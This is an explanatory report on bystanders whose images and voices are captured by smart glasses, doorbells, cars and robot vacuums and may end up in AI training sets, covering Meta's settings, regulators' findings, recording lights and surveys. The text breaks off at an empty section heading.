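# Bystanders in AI training data: recordings from consumer cameras, outside annotators and consent

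## Who bystanders are and why AI training uses recordings of them

Smart glasses, video doorbells, cars, home robots and voice recorders have cameras or microphones that record people other than their buyers. Companies use some of these recordings to train artificial intelligence. A bystander, or non-user, is someone a device records who neither owns it nor has accepted its terms. The person who operates the device is its owner or, for glasses, its wearer. Sensor data are whatever the device records. For smart glasses, these include voices, images of people nearby, location and habits of use, according to *Smart glasses* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD).

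Researchers define bystanders differently. Yao and colleagues' definition, given in *Inclusive Privacy Design for Older Adults Living in Ambient Assisted Living* (2022), covers people who do not own or directly use a smart home device but may still be involved in its use, including relatives who did not buy it and passers-by. In *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) define a bystander as someone within the device's range who has no contractual relationship with the vendor. In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) count any non-user in the camera's view who has not explicitly consented to the capture.

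The choice between a consent test and a contract test matters most for people who have agreed to some uses of a recording but not others. A friend who poses for a holiday clip has consented to the clip, so the friend is not a bystander under a consent test. But the friend has no agreement with the manufacturer, and so is still a bystander under a contract test. The contract test is more useful for questions about training, because the friend may not know that the clip could end up in a training set.

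Whether someone is a bystander also depends on the recording. For *The connected gaze*, the sociologist Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people in France about smart glasses, 7 of them users, and found that the positions of observer and observed increasingly overlap. Someone who wears camera glasses at work becomes a bystander when a neighbour's doorbell records them on the way home, even if one company made both devices.

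### What the owner has and the bystander lacks

A device's owner sets up an account, accepts terms and gets a settings page, usually with some way to delete recordings. The owner's consent may be of poor quality. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) points out that companies may bundle it with general terms or make it a condition of using the device. But the owner has at least been shown the terms and asked to accept them.

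Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 makers of doorbells and smart cameras. Some acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that left the device owner responsible for collecting other people's data. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 apps from mainland Chinese companies, 36 of which could operate cameras, and found no privacy controls for bystanders in any category of device. Both teams studied policies and apps, so their results show what companies offer bystanders in advance, but not how companies respond to bystanders' complaints.

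Many countries give people a right to see, correct or erase data about themselves, but few bystanders are likely to use it. The G7 authorities note that people who do not know about a recording will not try to use this right. Those who suspect they were recorded may not know which company has the recording. If they have no account with that company, nothing links them to the recording, so the company would probably have to search other people's files for their face or voice, which is itself intrusive.

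Owners and bystanders also want different things. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, of whom 232 wore camera glasses or might do so and 293 answered as bystanders. The bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more say before a recording starts, than the wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action. The survey asked about imagined scenes, and people may do less in real ones.

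Some people who use smart glasses, or would like to, also object to being recorded with them. According to the *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 43% of Germans aged 16 and over have used smart glasses or would like to, and 76% do not want others to record them with such glasses. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 19% fall into both groups.

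### People who are hard to classify

Saqib and colleagues, whose scheme He and colleagues adopt, divide smart home bystanders into visitors, people who live in the home, and uninvolved people such as neighbours. The people who live in the home are the hardest to classify. A partner or teenager may talk to a smart speaker every day without having seen its terms. An older person in assisted living may use a device constantly though someone else chose it and controls its settings. "Non-user" describes these people poorly, but they are still bystanders in relation to the vendor. Relatives tend to worry less than strangers about how an owner's device uses their data, but this may simply reflect trust in the owner and does not amount to agreement with the manufacturer.

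Guests can leave a monitored home, but nannies, home care attendants and cleaners work there and may risk their jobs by objecting. Bernd and colleagues surveyed 386 "incidental users" of smart devices and recommended better communication between these users and the devices' owners, according to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022). Communication may not be enough when the owner is also the employer. Domestic workers often have no authority over the surveillance technology they face, according to research reviewed in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026).

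Employees can be bystanders and camera operators at once. *RxBrain* (2026) describes Egocentric-10K, a robot research dataset with about 10,000 hours of first-person factory video from more than 2,000 workers. A worker who wears a camera on the job literally operates it, but the employer may have decided to record, and a colleague who walks into view may have had no say.

A parent who accepts terms on behalf of a household does not accept them for a visiting child, whose own parents have accepted nothing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a statement on smart glasses in October 2026. Its chair, Anu Talus, said at the time that children are especially at risk both when they use the glasses and when someone films them.

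People who talk with the wearer may not have consented to being recorded. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) reserves the word "subject" for a person with whom the wearer intends to interact and who has given some form of consent. Everyone else is a bystander. A person who answers a question in the street has agreed to talk, but it is a stretch to read that as agreement to be recorded, let alone to have the recording used for training. In *Smart glasses* (2026), the French regulator CNIL gives the example of a wearer who asks the glasses to translate what someone opposite is saying, which requires the system to record that person's voice. Recording only when the wearer speaks helps only in part, because the microphone still picks up anyone who talks at the same time, as *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) notes.

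### Why developers want real recordings

Training data are the examples from which a model learns its behaviour. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software gives the model an example, such as a short clip of a kitchen, and compares its output with the correct answer, such as the caption "a hand turns off the gas". The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. A model can also learn without captions by predicting hidden parts of raw video. But captions connect pictures and sounds to words and tasks, and developers need recordings with known answers to test the finished model. Writing these captions and labels by hand is called annotation.

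Egocentric, or first-person, video comes from a camera worn on the body. According to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), this footage is typically long and unscripted, and the camera's movement causes fast motion and sudden changes of light that can spoil the picture. But it shows hands and objects close up, and what the wearer is attending to. An assistant in a pair of glasses has to work with this kind of video, and ordinary photographs and films are a poor substitute for it, so researchers have assembled large collections. The best known, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours of daily life from 931 camera wearers in 74 locations. The EPIC-KITCHENS series covers unscripted activity in kitchens.

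Robot makers also want this footage because a person who washes up with a camera on their head demonstrates the task from roughly the position of a robot's own camera. *Ego Guidance* (2026) first combined about 230 hours of robot recordings with human video. One source of that video, Open-AoE, supplied 2,000 hours, cut into about a million annotated clips across 8,000 tasks. Another, Ego4D, had no usable action labels, so the researchers had to treat it as video without actions and filter it themselves. Their final tests on real robots drew on about 8,000 hours of robot data, so human video adds variety that robots have not yet recorded but does not replace robot recordings.

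Other collections aim for realism or completeness. *EgoLive* (2026) offers annotated recordings of people doing everyday tasks in real working settings. *ACE-Data-0* (2026) adds cameras around the scene, because a first-person view often hides the body and the surroundings. In an ordinary home, camera glasses and a security camera can capture the same two kinds of view.

Some products have to detect bystanders. Bitkom describes vacuum robots that tell rooms, objects and people apart with growing precision, cars whose sensors detect other road users, and doorbells that detect whether someone is there. It adds that humanoid robots will have to recognise the people they deal with. The developer of a dishwashing robot can discard every clip with a guest in the doorway and lose little, but the developer of a doorbell or driver-assistance system needs clips of passers-by because the model has to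 detect them.

None of this proves that developers need footage of people who do not know about it. Ego4D collected thousands of hours of video from people who wore cameras for the purpose. Customers' devices are attractive because they are already in more homes and streets than any research project could reach. Recruited wearers also meet other people, so their cameras can record bystanders. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists bystanders, sensitive places and workers' expertise among the things that data collection for robots may capture.

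### The stages from device to model

Liu and colleagues trace a doorbell recording from the camera to the vendor's cloud, and from there to a subcontractor who receives selected clips. Separately, the owner posts a clip to a neighbourhood group. The path is longer when a company also trains AI on the recording. Suppose someone wearing smart glasses in a café asks them to read out the menu while a waiter and the people at the next table are in the frame.

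1. Capture: the question switches on the camera, which takes in the waiter and the other guests along with the menu. A camera that is on does not always make a recording. Bitkom stresses that some devices process an image for one function and never store it.
2. Upload: the picture goes to the wearer's phone, to the company's servers, or both.
3. Selection: staff or software pick out recordings worth training on, for instance those where the assistant misread the menu.
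4. Redaction: software removes or blurs identifying parts such as faces, number plates or voices.
5. Annotation: people label or describe what is in the recording. They often work for an annotation vendor, an outside company that labels another company's data. Recordings from smart glasses that workers annotated reportedly included bathroom visits and banking details, according to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*.
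6. Training: the labelled recording becomes one of the examples that shape the model, which may retain traces of it.
7. Reuse: the company keeps the recording for later models or other products, or passes it on.

The order of the stages varies, and a company may skip one. Redaction can happen on the device before upload, or only after people have seen the footage. The wearer chooses at the first stage and perhaps, through the settings, at the second and third, while the waiter has no choice at any stage.

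### Controller, processor and consent

Three terms from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recur at every stage. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as a vendor that labels footage to a client's instructions. Consent is a person's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a particular use of their data.

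The first two terms determine whom a bystander should ask for deletion. Liu and colleagues found that Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, describes the device owner as the controller and itself as only a processor. The EDPB takes the view in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that a wearer, a manufacturer or the provider of an AI service can each be a controller, alone or jointly, depending on who makes the decisions. Purely private use by the wearer falls outside the GDPR, but manufacturers and service providers cannot transfer their own duties to the wearer.

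The G7 authorities concede that consent can be "practically impossible" to obtain from people in the background of a recording. The EDPB reached a similar view, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. It also thought that companies would struggle to justify AI training under the main alternative, "legitimate interests", which needs no consent but must be balanced against the rights of the person recorded. That position may soon change, because in early December 2026 EU member states were backing changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a basis for AI training and remove the unconditional right to object, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

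## How a recording gets from a device to a training set

Whether a recording of a bystander can reach a training set depends largely on which function the owner used. If someone wearing Meta's Ray-Ban or Oakley AI glasses photographs a street, for example, the picture goes to the wearer's phone, and Meta says it does not train on it. If the wearer asks Meta AI, the built-in assistant, about the same street, a picture of it goes to Meta's servers, and Meta may train on it.

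### What makes the glasses record

A wearer of Meta's AI glasses can take a photo or video with a button or by voice. The wearer starts the assistant by saying "Hey Meta" or, if the app settings allow it, by holding down the touchpad. Some commands, such as "pause music" while music is playing, need no wake phrase. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), a voice interaction also includes any background sound, which may contain other people's voices.

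Some questions also switch on the camera. When Meta introduced this function in early 2024, wearers had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before their question, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. Late that year Meta loosened the rule, and the assistant now works out from the question whether it needs a picture, so "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" is enough. These pictures do not appear in the wearer's camera roll, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, so a wearer may not notice that the glasses took one.

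The looser rule makes the assistant easier to use, but also makes accidental pictures more likely. Under the old rule, an accidental picture required the software to mistakenly detect "Hey Meta" and then "look and tell me". Now, once the software has mistakenly detected "Hey Meta", a remark to a friend such as "what's that on your sleeve?" may be enough.

Meta has offered Live AI in the United States and Canada. It lets the wearer talk continuously with the assistant, which can receive video clips as well as single pictures. One command starts the session, and the glasses need no new command when someone else walks into view. Even a wearer who starts the session on purpose cannot know then who will pass by, and may forget that it is running.

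Meta is also testing prototype smart glasses that could take a photo every few seconds and sample sound throughout the day without a command, according to The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Sarwar's *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses* (2026) describes the aim as supplying an AI agent with information about the wearer's life. Meta says it will not store the raw footage, but it could still train on information extracted from the footage.

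### What the Hamburg authority found

Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta's services in Germany, published a 53-page study of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 10 September 2026. Its team included specialists in social networks, technical data protection and AI law (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators set up first-generation glasses in a laboratory, took them apart and tried to read the memory chip. They also unpacked the companion app on an Android phone and intercepted its network traffic. In March and April 2026, they filed access requests through Meta's account pages to see what data the company would hand over.

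Meta encrypts most of the traffic between the app and its servers, so the investigators could not read it. They could read one channel, which carried diagnostic data each time the app synchronised, including the phone's model, its operating system and a persistent identifier for the device. They could not read the memory chip because it had no accessible contacts and did not fit standard adapters.

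The app's own storage was more informative. Some empty database tables had names that suggest face recognition, and one log recorded the time of each voice command, the stages the assistant went through and the text of its answer. The log did not record whether Meta kept a picture afterwards. Decrypting the traffic would have shown the investigators only what the app uploaded, because Meta uses its own servers to select recordings and train on them.

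The investigators also tested accidental activation. They found that the wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer of the glasses said it, and attributed this to the arrangement of the five microphones. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The system could usually detect the mistake and stop recording.

UploadVR, by contrast, blames accidental activation for some of the intimate pictures that Meta's contractors saw. Both accounts can be true, because reviewers see pictures from many wearers, and an error that is rare on one device can still produce many pictures across all the glasses in use. Hamburg's tests also measured how often the software mishears the wake phrase, whereas the loosened rule affects what happens after that. Some of the pictures may also come from wearers who asked a question on purpose without thinking about what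 else was in view.

The study has other limits. Nicolaus (2026) points out in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the authority does not always explain how it reached its results, for instance the distances and angles from which it checked the recording light. Two weeks after the study came out, Meta also launched its third generation of Ray-Ban glasses (Schoon 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*), so the model that the investigators took apart was two generations old.

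### What Meta keeps, and which settings stop reuse

The retailer Sunglass Hut tells customers that Meta does not train on photos and videos that stay in the phone's gallery, including those the wearer took by voice command. In 2025, a Meta spokesperson gave the same assurance, but only about current practice, The Decoder reported.

Wearers can also turn on "cloud media", which sends their ordinary photos and videos to Meta for functions such as sharing a picture by voice. Meta deletes these copies after 30 days, according to its *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Reports differ on whether Meta can train AI on the copies before then. MacRumors (2025) reported that it could, while Engadget reported Meta's assurance that it does not, whatever the setting. Meta's (2026) UK privacy policy, which took effect on 12 October, fits Engadget's report better. In the policy, Meta claims the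 right to improve its AI with media from exchanges with the assistant, but describes cloud processing only as a way to provide photo and video features.

Pictures the wearer sends to the assistant have much less protection. Under the United States policy that took effect in October 2025, Meta may use them to improve its products, including the models behind the assistant. Contractors review and label some of them. For a long time, American wearers could avoid this only by not using the assistant's camera functions. In September 2026 Meta agreed to stop training on the glasses' visual data if the wearer opts out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The opt-out also affects whether workers can review the pictures (Bell, 2026, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*).

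A single setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", controls storage, human review and training, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). It is on by default. When it is off, a picture of a bystander still leaves the phone, because the assistant needs the picture to answer the wearer's question.

Meta handles voice recordings differently. In April 2025 it told owners in the United States by email that the assistant's camera functions would stay on unless they turned off "Hey Meta", and that they could no longer refuse to have their voice recordings stored. Meta keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year. When it detects that the glasses were activated by mistake, it labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days. Wearers can delete recordings sooner, and Meta says it then stops using them.

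In the UK, wearers can choose whether Meta stores their voice recordings. Under the October 2026 policy, Meta uses transcripts of exchanges with the assistant to improve its products even if the wearer refuses to have recordings stored. A bystander's words may therefore enter the training data even without the voice recording.

| What the glasses record | Where it goes | Default for training | What the wearer can do |
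|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo or video | Wearer's phone | Not used | Nothing needed |
| Ordinary photo or video with cloud media on | Meta's servers, for 30 days | Not used, according to Meta | Turn off cloud media |
| Picture or clip for the assistant | Meta's servers | Used | Turn off "Store visual data from AI experiences" |
| Voice recording, United States | Meta's servers, for up to a year | Used | Delete recordings, or turn off "Hey Meta" |
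| Voice recording, UK | Meta's servers | Used only if the wearer allows storage | Leave storage off |
| Transcript of an exchange, UK | Meta's servers | Used, even with voice storage off | Turn off the assistant |

The Hamburg investigators found that even wearers who use these controls may leave data behind. Deleting a chat with the assistant did not delete the query from a separate voice log in another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings stopped new ones from being stored but did not delete old ones. Meta lets people who appear in a wearer's exchanges object to training, but the objection does not cover data Meta already has, and the procedure is much more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out.

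In November 2026, United States senators asked whether Meta's glasses send images of strangers into AI training (Komando, 2026, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*). Meta's policies allow it to train AI on pictures of strangers that a wearer sends to the assistant, unless the wearer has opted out. Meta says it filters pictures before reviewers see them, to protect people's privacy.

### Other devices

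People wearing camera glasses usually decide when to record, but a video doorbell typically starts when it detects movement, so a bystander can set it off just by walking past. The doorbell company then has the video on its servers and may want to use it for training. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of using customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent from them. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million but denied that it had broken the law. The case did not address consent from the people who came to customers' doors.

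A car's cameras record pedestrians and other drivers throughout a journey. The maker cannot upload everything, so software in the car selects short clips. Tesla asks owners whether they agree to share such data. Pedestrians have no comparable choice, and would have to recognise the make of a passing car to know which company to ask.

Robot vacuums record inside the home. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that a set of images leaked online came from special test robots, not from models on sale. Paid collectors and employees had taken the robots home and signed agreements to send video back for training. iRobot left them to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms. These agreements are a better basis for consent than a setting deep in an app, because the participants knew what the robot was for. But the arrangement made one member of the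 household responsible for everyone else who lived there or visited.

Meeting recorders have the same problem with sound. One person with an account invites an automated note-taker to a call, and it transcribes everyone. The others may see the note-taker in the list of participants, but only the account holder has dealt with the company. In August 2025 a man without an Otter account sued Otter, a transcription company, in California, alleging that its note-taker had recorded him without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its models.

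Smart speakers are older, and their makers have already changed some of their rules on human review. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that contractors heard intimate conversations from Amazon's Echo speakers, and The Guardian reported the same of Apple's Siri. According to UploadVR, Apple then made human review opt-in, while Google includes users of its Gemini assistant unless they opt out. Makers of new products, such as Samsung, whose camera glasses are due in December 2026, also have to choose between opt-in and opt-out.

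### Schemes that pay for recordings

Some companies pay people to record. This solves part of the consent problem, because the person with the camera or phone knows what the recording is for and is paid for it.

The app Neon paid people for recordings of their calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It became one of the most popular free apps in Apple's US store in September 2025. According to TechCrunch, it offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and up to $30 a day for calls to anyone else. Neon said it recorded both sides only when both people used the app. It took the service offline within days, after TechCrunch found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

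Recording one side of a call protects the other person's voice, but much less of their private life. A Neon user who says "so the hospital is keeping you in until Friday, Anna?" has recorded Anna's first name and a fact about her health. The payment also gave users a reason to make more and longer calls with people who were not paid.

TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Eufy, the security camera brand of the electronics company Anker, had offered camera owners $2 for each video of someone stealing a package or trying car doors, and had suggested that they could stage thefts themselves. Owners could stage a theft without filming a stranger, but a video of a real theft shows a person who would be unlikely to agree to appear in a training set, and perhaps a passing neighbour.

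Robot developers pay for first-person video of chores. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that Objectways, a data company in southern India, employed people to fold towels repeatedly while wearing cameras. Filming at a desk keeps most bystanders out of the footage, but some developers want large amounts of video from ordinary homes, where filming is harder to control. In September 2025 the robot maker Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to collect such video. A resident who agrees to wear a camera at home may also record a flatmate, a cleaner or a child's friend.

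### Which recordings companies keep

Devices produce far more recordings than people can label, so companies have to choose which ones to use. The simplest method is to take a random sample. This is good for testing because it shows how well the product works for typical users. It is less useful for training because models improve by correcting errors, and most of the sample repeats what the model already does well.

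For training, developers therefore look for failures. These can include cases where the model had low confidence, two models disagreed, or the user rephrased a question or cut the answer off. According to Meta's voice notice, trained reviewers are especially helpful with speech that "machines are likely to misinterpret". For pictures, contractors rate whether the assistant's answers were useful or accurate.

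Tesla has explained its method in more detail. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, described 221 triggers for collecting clips from customers' cars. One trigger was a disagreement between the radar and the cameras, and another was an object that the model detected only intermittently. Engineers labelled the clips, trained a new model and ran it silently in customers' cars to find more mistakes to collect.

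A small calculation shows how strongly this tilts a training set towards unusual cases. Suppose that wearers send an assistant one million pictures and that it fails on 1% of them, or 10,000. The company keeps half of the failures and one in a hundred of the rest:

- failures kept: 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000
- other pictures kept: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

Failures then make up about a third of the kept pictures, although they were 1% of all pictures. A bystander in a failed picture is 50 times as likely to end up in the set as a bystander in any other picture.

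Selecting recordings in which the model failed affects some bystanders more than others. Models tend to fail in poor light, in crowds, with accents that were scarce in earlier training data, and with people whose posture or equipment is uncommon, such as some wheelchair users. Accidental recordings are also likely to count as failures, because the assistant receives a picture without a sensible question and probably gives a poor answer. Makers also have a reason to keep recordings in which the device woke by mistake, since training on them can reduce such mistakes. This is an inference from how selection generally works, and a particular company's rules may differ.

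### A rough estimate of the scale

Meta's policies do not give the share of assistant pictures that the company keeps for training, so any estimate of how many bystanders are in them needs invented inputs. The four below are all made up, to show how the number behaves:

- glasses in regular use: 10 million
- pictures each pair sends to the assistant per day: 2
- share of those pictures the company keeps for training: 1%
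- bystanders per picture: 0.5

Multiplying the first two gives 20 million pictures a day, of which the company keeps 200,000. Bystanders appear 100,000 times a day in the pictures it keeps, or 36.5 million times a year. The number of different people is smaller, because a wearer's partner or a colleague at the next desk might account for hundreds of those appearances.

The share kept is the most uncertain input. If it is 0.01% instead of 1%, the result falls to 1,000 appearances a day, or 365,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that kept pictures contain as many bystanders, on average, as the others. The real number would be higher if the company prefers difficult pictures and crowded scenes are more difficult. With one bystander per kept picture instead of 0.5, the result would double.

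Continuous recording could matter more than any of this. If 1% of the glasses ran one ten-minute Live AI session a day and sent one frame a second, they would send 60 million frames a day (100,000 sessions of 600 frames), three times the number of single pictures. Many of these frames would show the same people, but ten minutes of recording in a street would also capture many people who would never have appeared in the single pictures.

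Accidental pictures add less to the total, but there are still many. If each pair of glasses takes one every 100 days, 10 million pairs would send Meta 100,000 a day. The opt-out reduces the total only in proportion to the share of wearers who use it. If one in ten opts out, and they use the assistant as much as everyone else, the daily 100,000 would fall to 90,000.

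## Whether people nearby can notice or refuse a recording

Bystanders can choose whether to appear in training data only if they recognise the device as a camera or microphone, understand the signal that it is recording, know that the company may train AI on the recording, and have a way to refuse that reaches the company. Refusing only to the wearer does not remove the company's copy.

Noticing or refusing a recording is easier with some devices than others. A doorbell camera stays in one place, so its owner can put up a sign at the gate, but a courier who objects still has to deliver the parcel. People on a call can hang up if they notice an automated note-taker. Smart glasses look like ordinary glasses and go wherever the wearer goes. Most of the evidence concerns smart glasses.

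### Recognising the glasses

About 41 million people in Germany wear glasses, according to *Big Brother is watching* (2026), a press release from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Seeing that a stranger wears glasses therefore doesn't help a bystander notice a recording. HateAid also found that 65% of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, as Soares reports. In the United States, Security.org surveyed more than 1,000 adults for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). Only 20% were very confident that they could recognise camera glasses, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), while 72% worried about secret recording in public.

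HateAid wants Germany to ban the sale of Meta's glasses. Soares doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, and the result could depend heavily on whether people judged a close-up photograph or a face across a room. Security.org's survey supports the same conclusion, but it measured confidence, and people who feel sure may still be wrong.

GameStar's *Heimliche Aufnahmen mit Smartglasses sind ein wachsendes Problem* (2026) recommends simple tricks and a phone app for spotting smart glasses. Such apps generally detect the Bluetooth signals that glasses send out, which can include a code for the manufacturer. They can warn that a pair is nearby, but they can't identify the wearer or tell whether the glasses are recording. A headset from the same manufacturer may set off a false alarm.

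### What the recording light shows

Meta's glasses have a small white light on the front of the frame. The Irish data protection authority criticised the light on the 2021 model, and Meta then made it larger, according to Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. The Hamburg authority checked the light on the two generations that followed. PPC Land describes what it found:

| What the wearer does | First generation | Second generation |
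|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo | Bright flash of about one second | Light comes on |
| Records a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asks the assistant about the surroundings | Dim glow | No light |

Nicolaus reports that the authority found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and that usually only people standing close to the wearer and looking at the glasses almost head-on could recognise it.

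The last row of the table matters most for training. The second-generation glasses turn on a light for ordinary photos, which Meta says it doesn't use for training, but not for pictures sent to the assistant, which it may use. Avoiding the light therefore doesn't protect bystanders from having their images used for training.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, disagrees with Hamburg about the light. It can ban recording devices that pass as everyday objects, as it did in 2017 with a talking doll called Cayla. Its staff looked at several Ray-Ban Meta models from different distances and in different lighting, and concluded that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away. The regulator sees no grounds for a ban.

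Outsiders cannot easily compare the two tests because the regulator refused to show the news organisation Correctiv its record of the inspection, and the Hamburg authority does not state the distances and angles it used. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said he could understand the regulator's decision in the abstract but could have imagined a different one.

The two bodies also answered different questions. The regulator had to decide whether the glasses are a disguised recording device, while Hamburg asked whether people learn enough about what happens to their data. Hamburg concluded that people would not learn enough from the light alone, even if they saw it, so a light could satisfy the regulator without meeting Hamburg's standard.

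Even if the regulator is right about five metres, that distance leaves little time to react. Two people walking towards each other at 1.4 metres per second each cover it in 1.8 seconds. The person with the camera has already taken the photo by the time the other person sees the flash.

People who see the light may also misunderstand it. In HateAid's survey, 61% of adults did not recognise it as a recording signal. If half the people in a picture could see the light and HateAid's figure held for them, about one in five would both see it and know what it meant. Understanding may improve as the glasses become more common, especially if every manufacturer uses the same signal. A Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to have a visible recording light.

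### Covering the light

A wearer who wants to record in secret can try to cover the light. Meta's glasses have a sensor next to the light that should stop the camera when something blocks it. The Hamburg investigators found that certain stickers and paints hid the light but let enough daylight reach the sensor for the camera to keep working. They also found that the glasses checked the sensor only when a video started, so a wearer could start recording and then cover the light.

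According to Schäfer's *Ray-Ban Meta*, the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond also found that cheap stickers could hide the light, and Meta is taking legal action against companies that sell such accessories.

Meta released an update against tampering in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Meta smart glasses close a major privacy loophole to prevent nefarious tampering*) and announced another in August (Bell, 2026, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*). An independent test in September found that the glasses no longer record if the wearer covers the recording light at any time (TechRadar, *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*). Previously, wearers could cover the light after starting a video. Stickers that let daylight through are harder to detect, because the sensor still measures almost as much light. The update also doesn't make the light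 easier to see.

In November 2026 Google described similar protection for its glasses, which run its Gemini assistant. The light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, and sensors are meant to block the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, notes that this is still a design intention and advises readers to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

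Google also requires wearers to accept terms before they can use the glasses. The terms forbid covering the light, filming in sensitive places and recording people without their permission. Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms. Apps in its store may not change how the light works, and its advertising rules forbid promoting products that hide recording lights. But Google can enforce the terms only if it finds out about a breach, and a bystander who wanted to report one would probably not know the wearer's name or account.

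When a wearer asks the assistant a question, Google relies less on bystanders noticing anything. It says it does not use pictures taken for these questions to train AI, and it has designed the glasses to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. These measures protect even people who never see the glasses, but bystanders would have no sign if Google changed its policy.

### Knowing about the training

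A light can show that a wearable camera is on, but not whether the wearer will keep the picture on their phone or post it online. Luxembourg's data protection authority notes that people nearby may not know that an AI system will analyse the recording.

Reuter reports that, in the Hamburg authority's view, wearers would have to do something extra, such as show a pictogram or speak to the people around them. They would need to explain that Meta's assistant may receive the picture and, if training is on, that Meta may use it to develop its models. Few wearers are likely to explain this to the next table in a café, and those who have never opened the settings may not know about the training themselves. Whether European law requires such a notice is a separate question.

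Finding out about a recording later does not help people much. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is very hard to prove a company used someone's data to train AI, because outsiders cannot see what the models train on.

### What bystanders and wearers ask for

In a 2026 survey by the market research institute MARKET, 69% of people in Austria aged 16 and over said they feel uneasy when someone near them wears smart glasses, and 41% said they feel very uneasy, according to APA-OTS's *Umfrage zeigt* (2026). Among those aged 60 and over, half feel very uneasy. The campaign group #aufstehn, which commissioned the survey, wants a ban, so it had an interest in a high figure.

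The industry association Bitkom has the opposite interest but got similar results. In its survey, 82% wanted devices to show clearly when they are recording. According to Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026), 62% would not let people with smart glasses into their home.

Google's own research with bystanders, as Pogorelec summarises it, also found that they worried most about secret filming and thought a sign of recording would help them most. But a sign only tells people about a recording, and the bystanders Wang and colleagues surveyed also wanted a say before it starts, which wearers were less willing to give them. Manufacturers can add a better light without asking wearers to give anything up, but giving bystanders a real choice would mean sometimes preventing wearers from taking pictures they want.

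### Asking the wearer

A bystander who notices the glasses can ask the wearer to stop recording or delete the picture. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this requires knowing about the recording and then walking up to the wearer. Some people would find that frightening or embarrassing. Even a wearer who agrees may be unable to help. Pictures taken for Meta's assistant do not appear in the glasses' camera roll, so the wearer would have to find and delete the exchange in the app, and Meta might already have selected the picture for training.

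Other wearers film people in order to publish their reactions, so an objection gives them more material. Researchers at the University of Sydney examined 350 Instagram videos that "pick-up" creators posted between 2023 and 2026, according to GMX's *Smart glasses give men the opportunity to 'stalk and harass' women*. The videos showed men with camera glasses approaching women in gyms, shops, workplaces and on beaches, and the researchers classified the behaviour in about 60% of them as potential harassment. The researchers chose creators who publish such videos, so the sample cannot show how common this is among wearers. HateAid says that victims often discover footage of themselves online years later.

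Some people joke about singing Disney songs when they notice a camera, according to *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026). Presumably, the song would trigger a platform's copyright filter, which would block the video. That might keep the video off social media, but it would not stop a company from training on a still picture, which has no sound.

### Gestures, badges and phone signals

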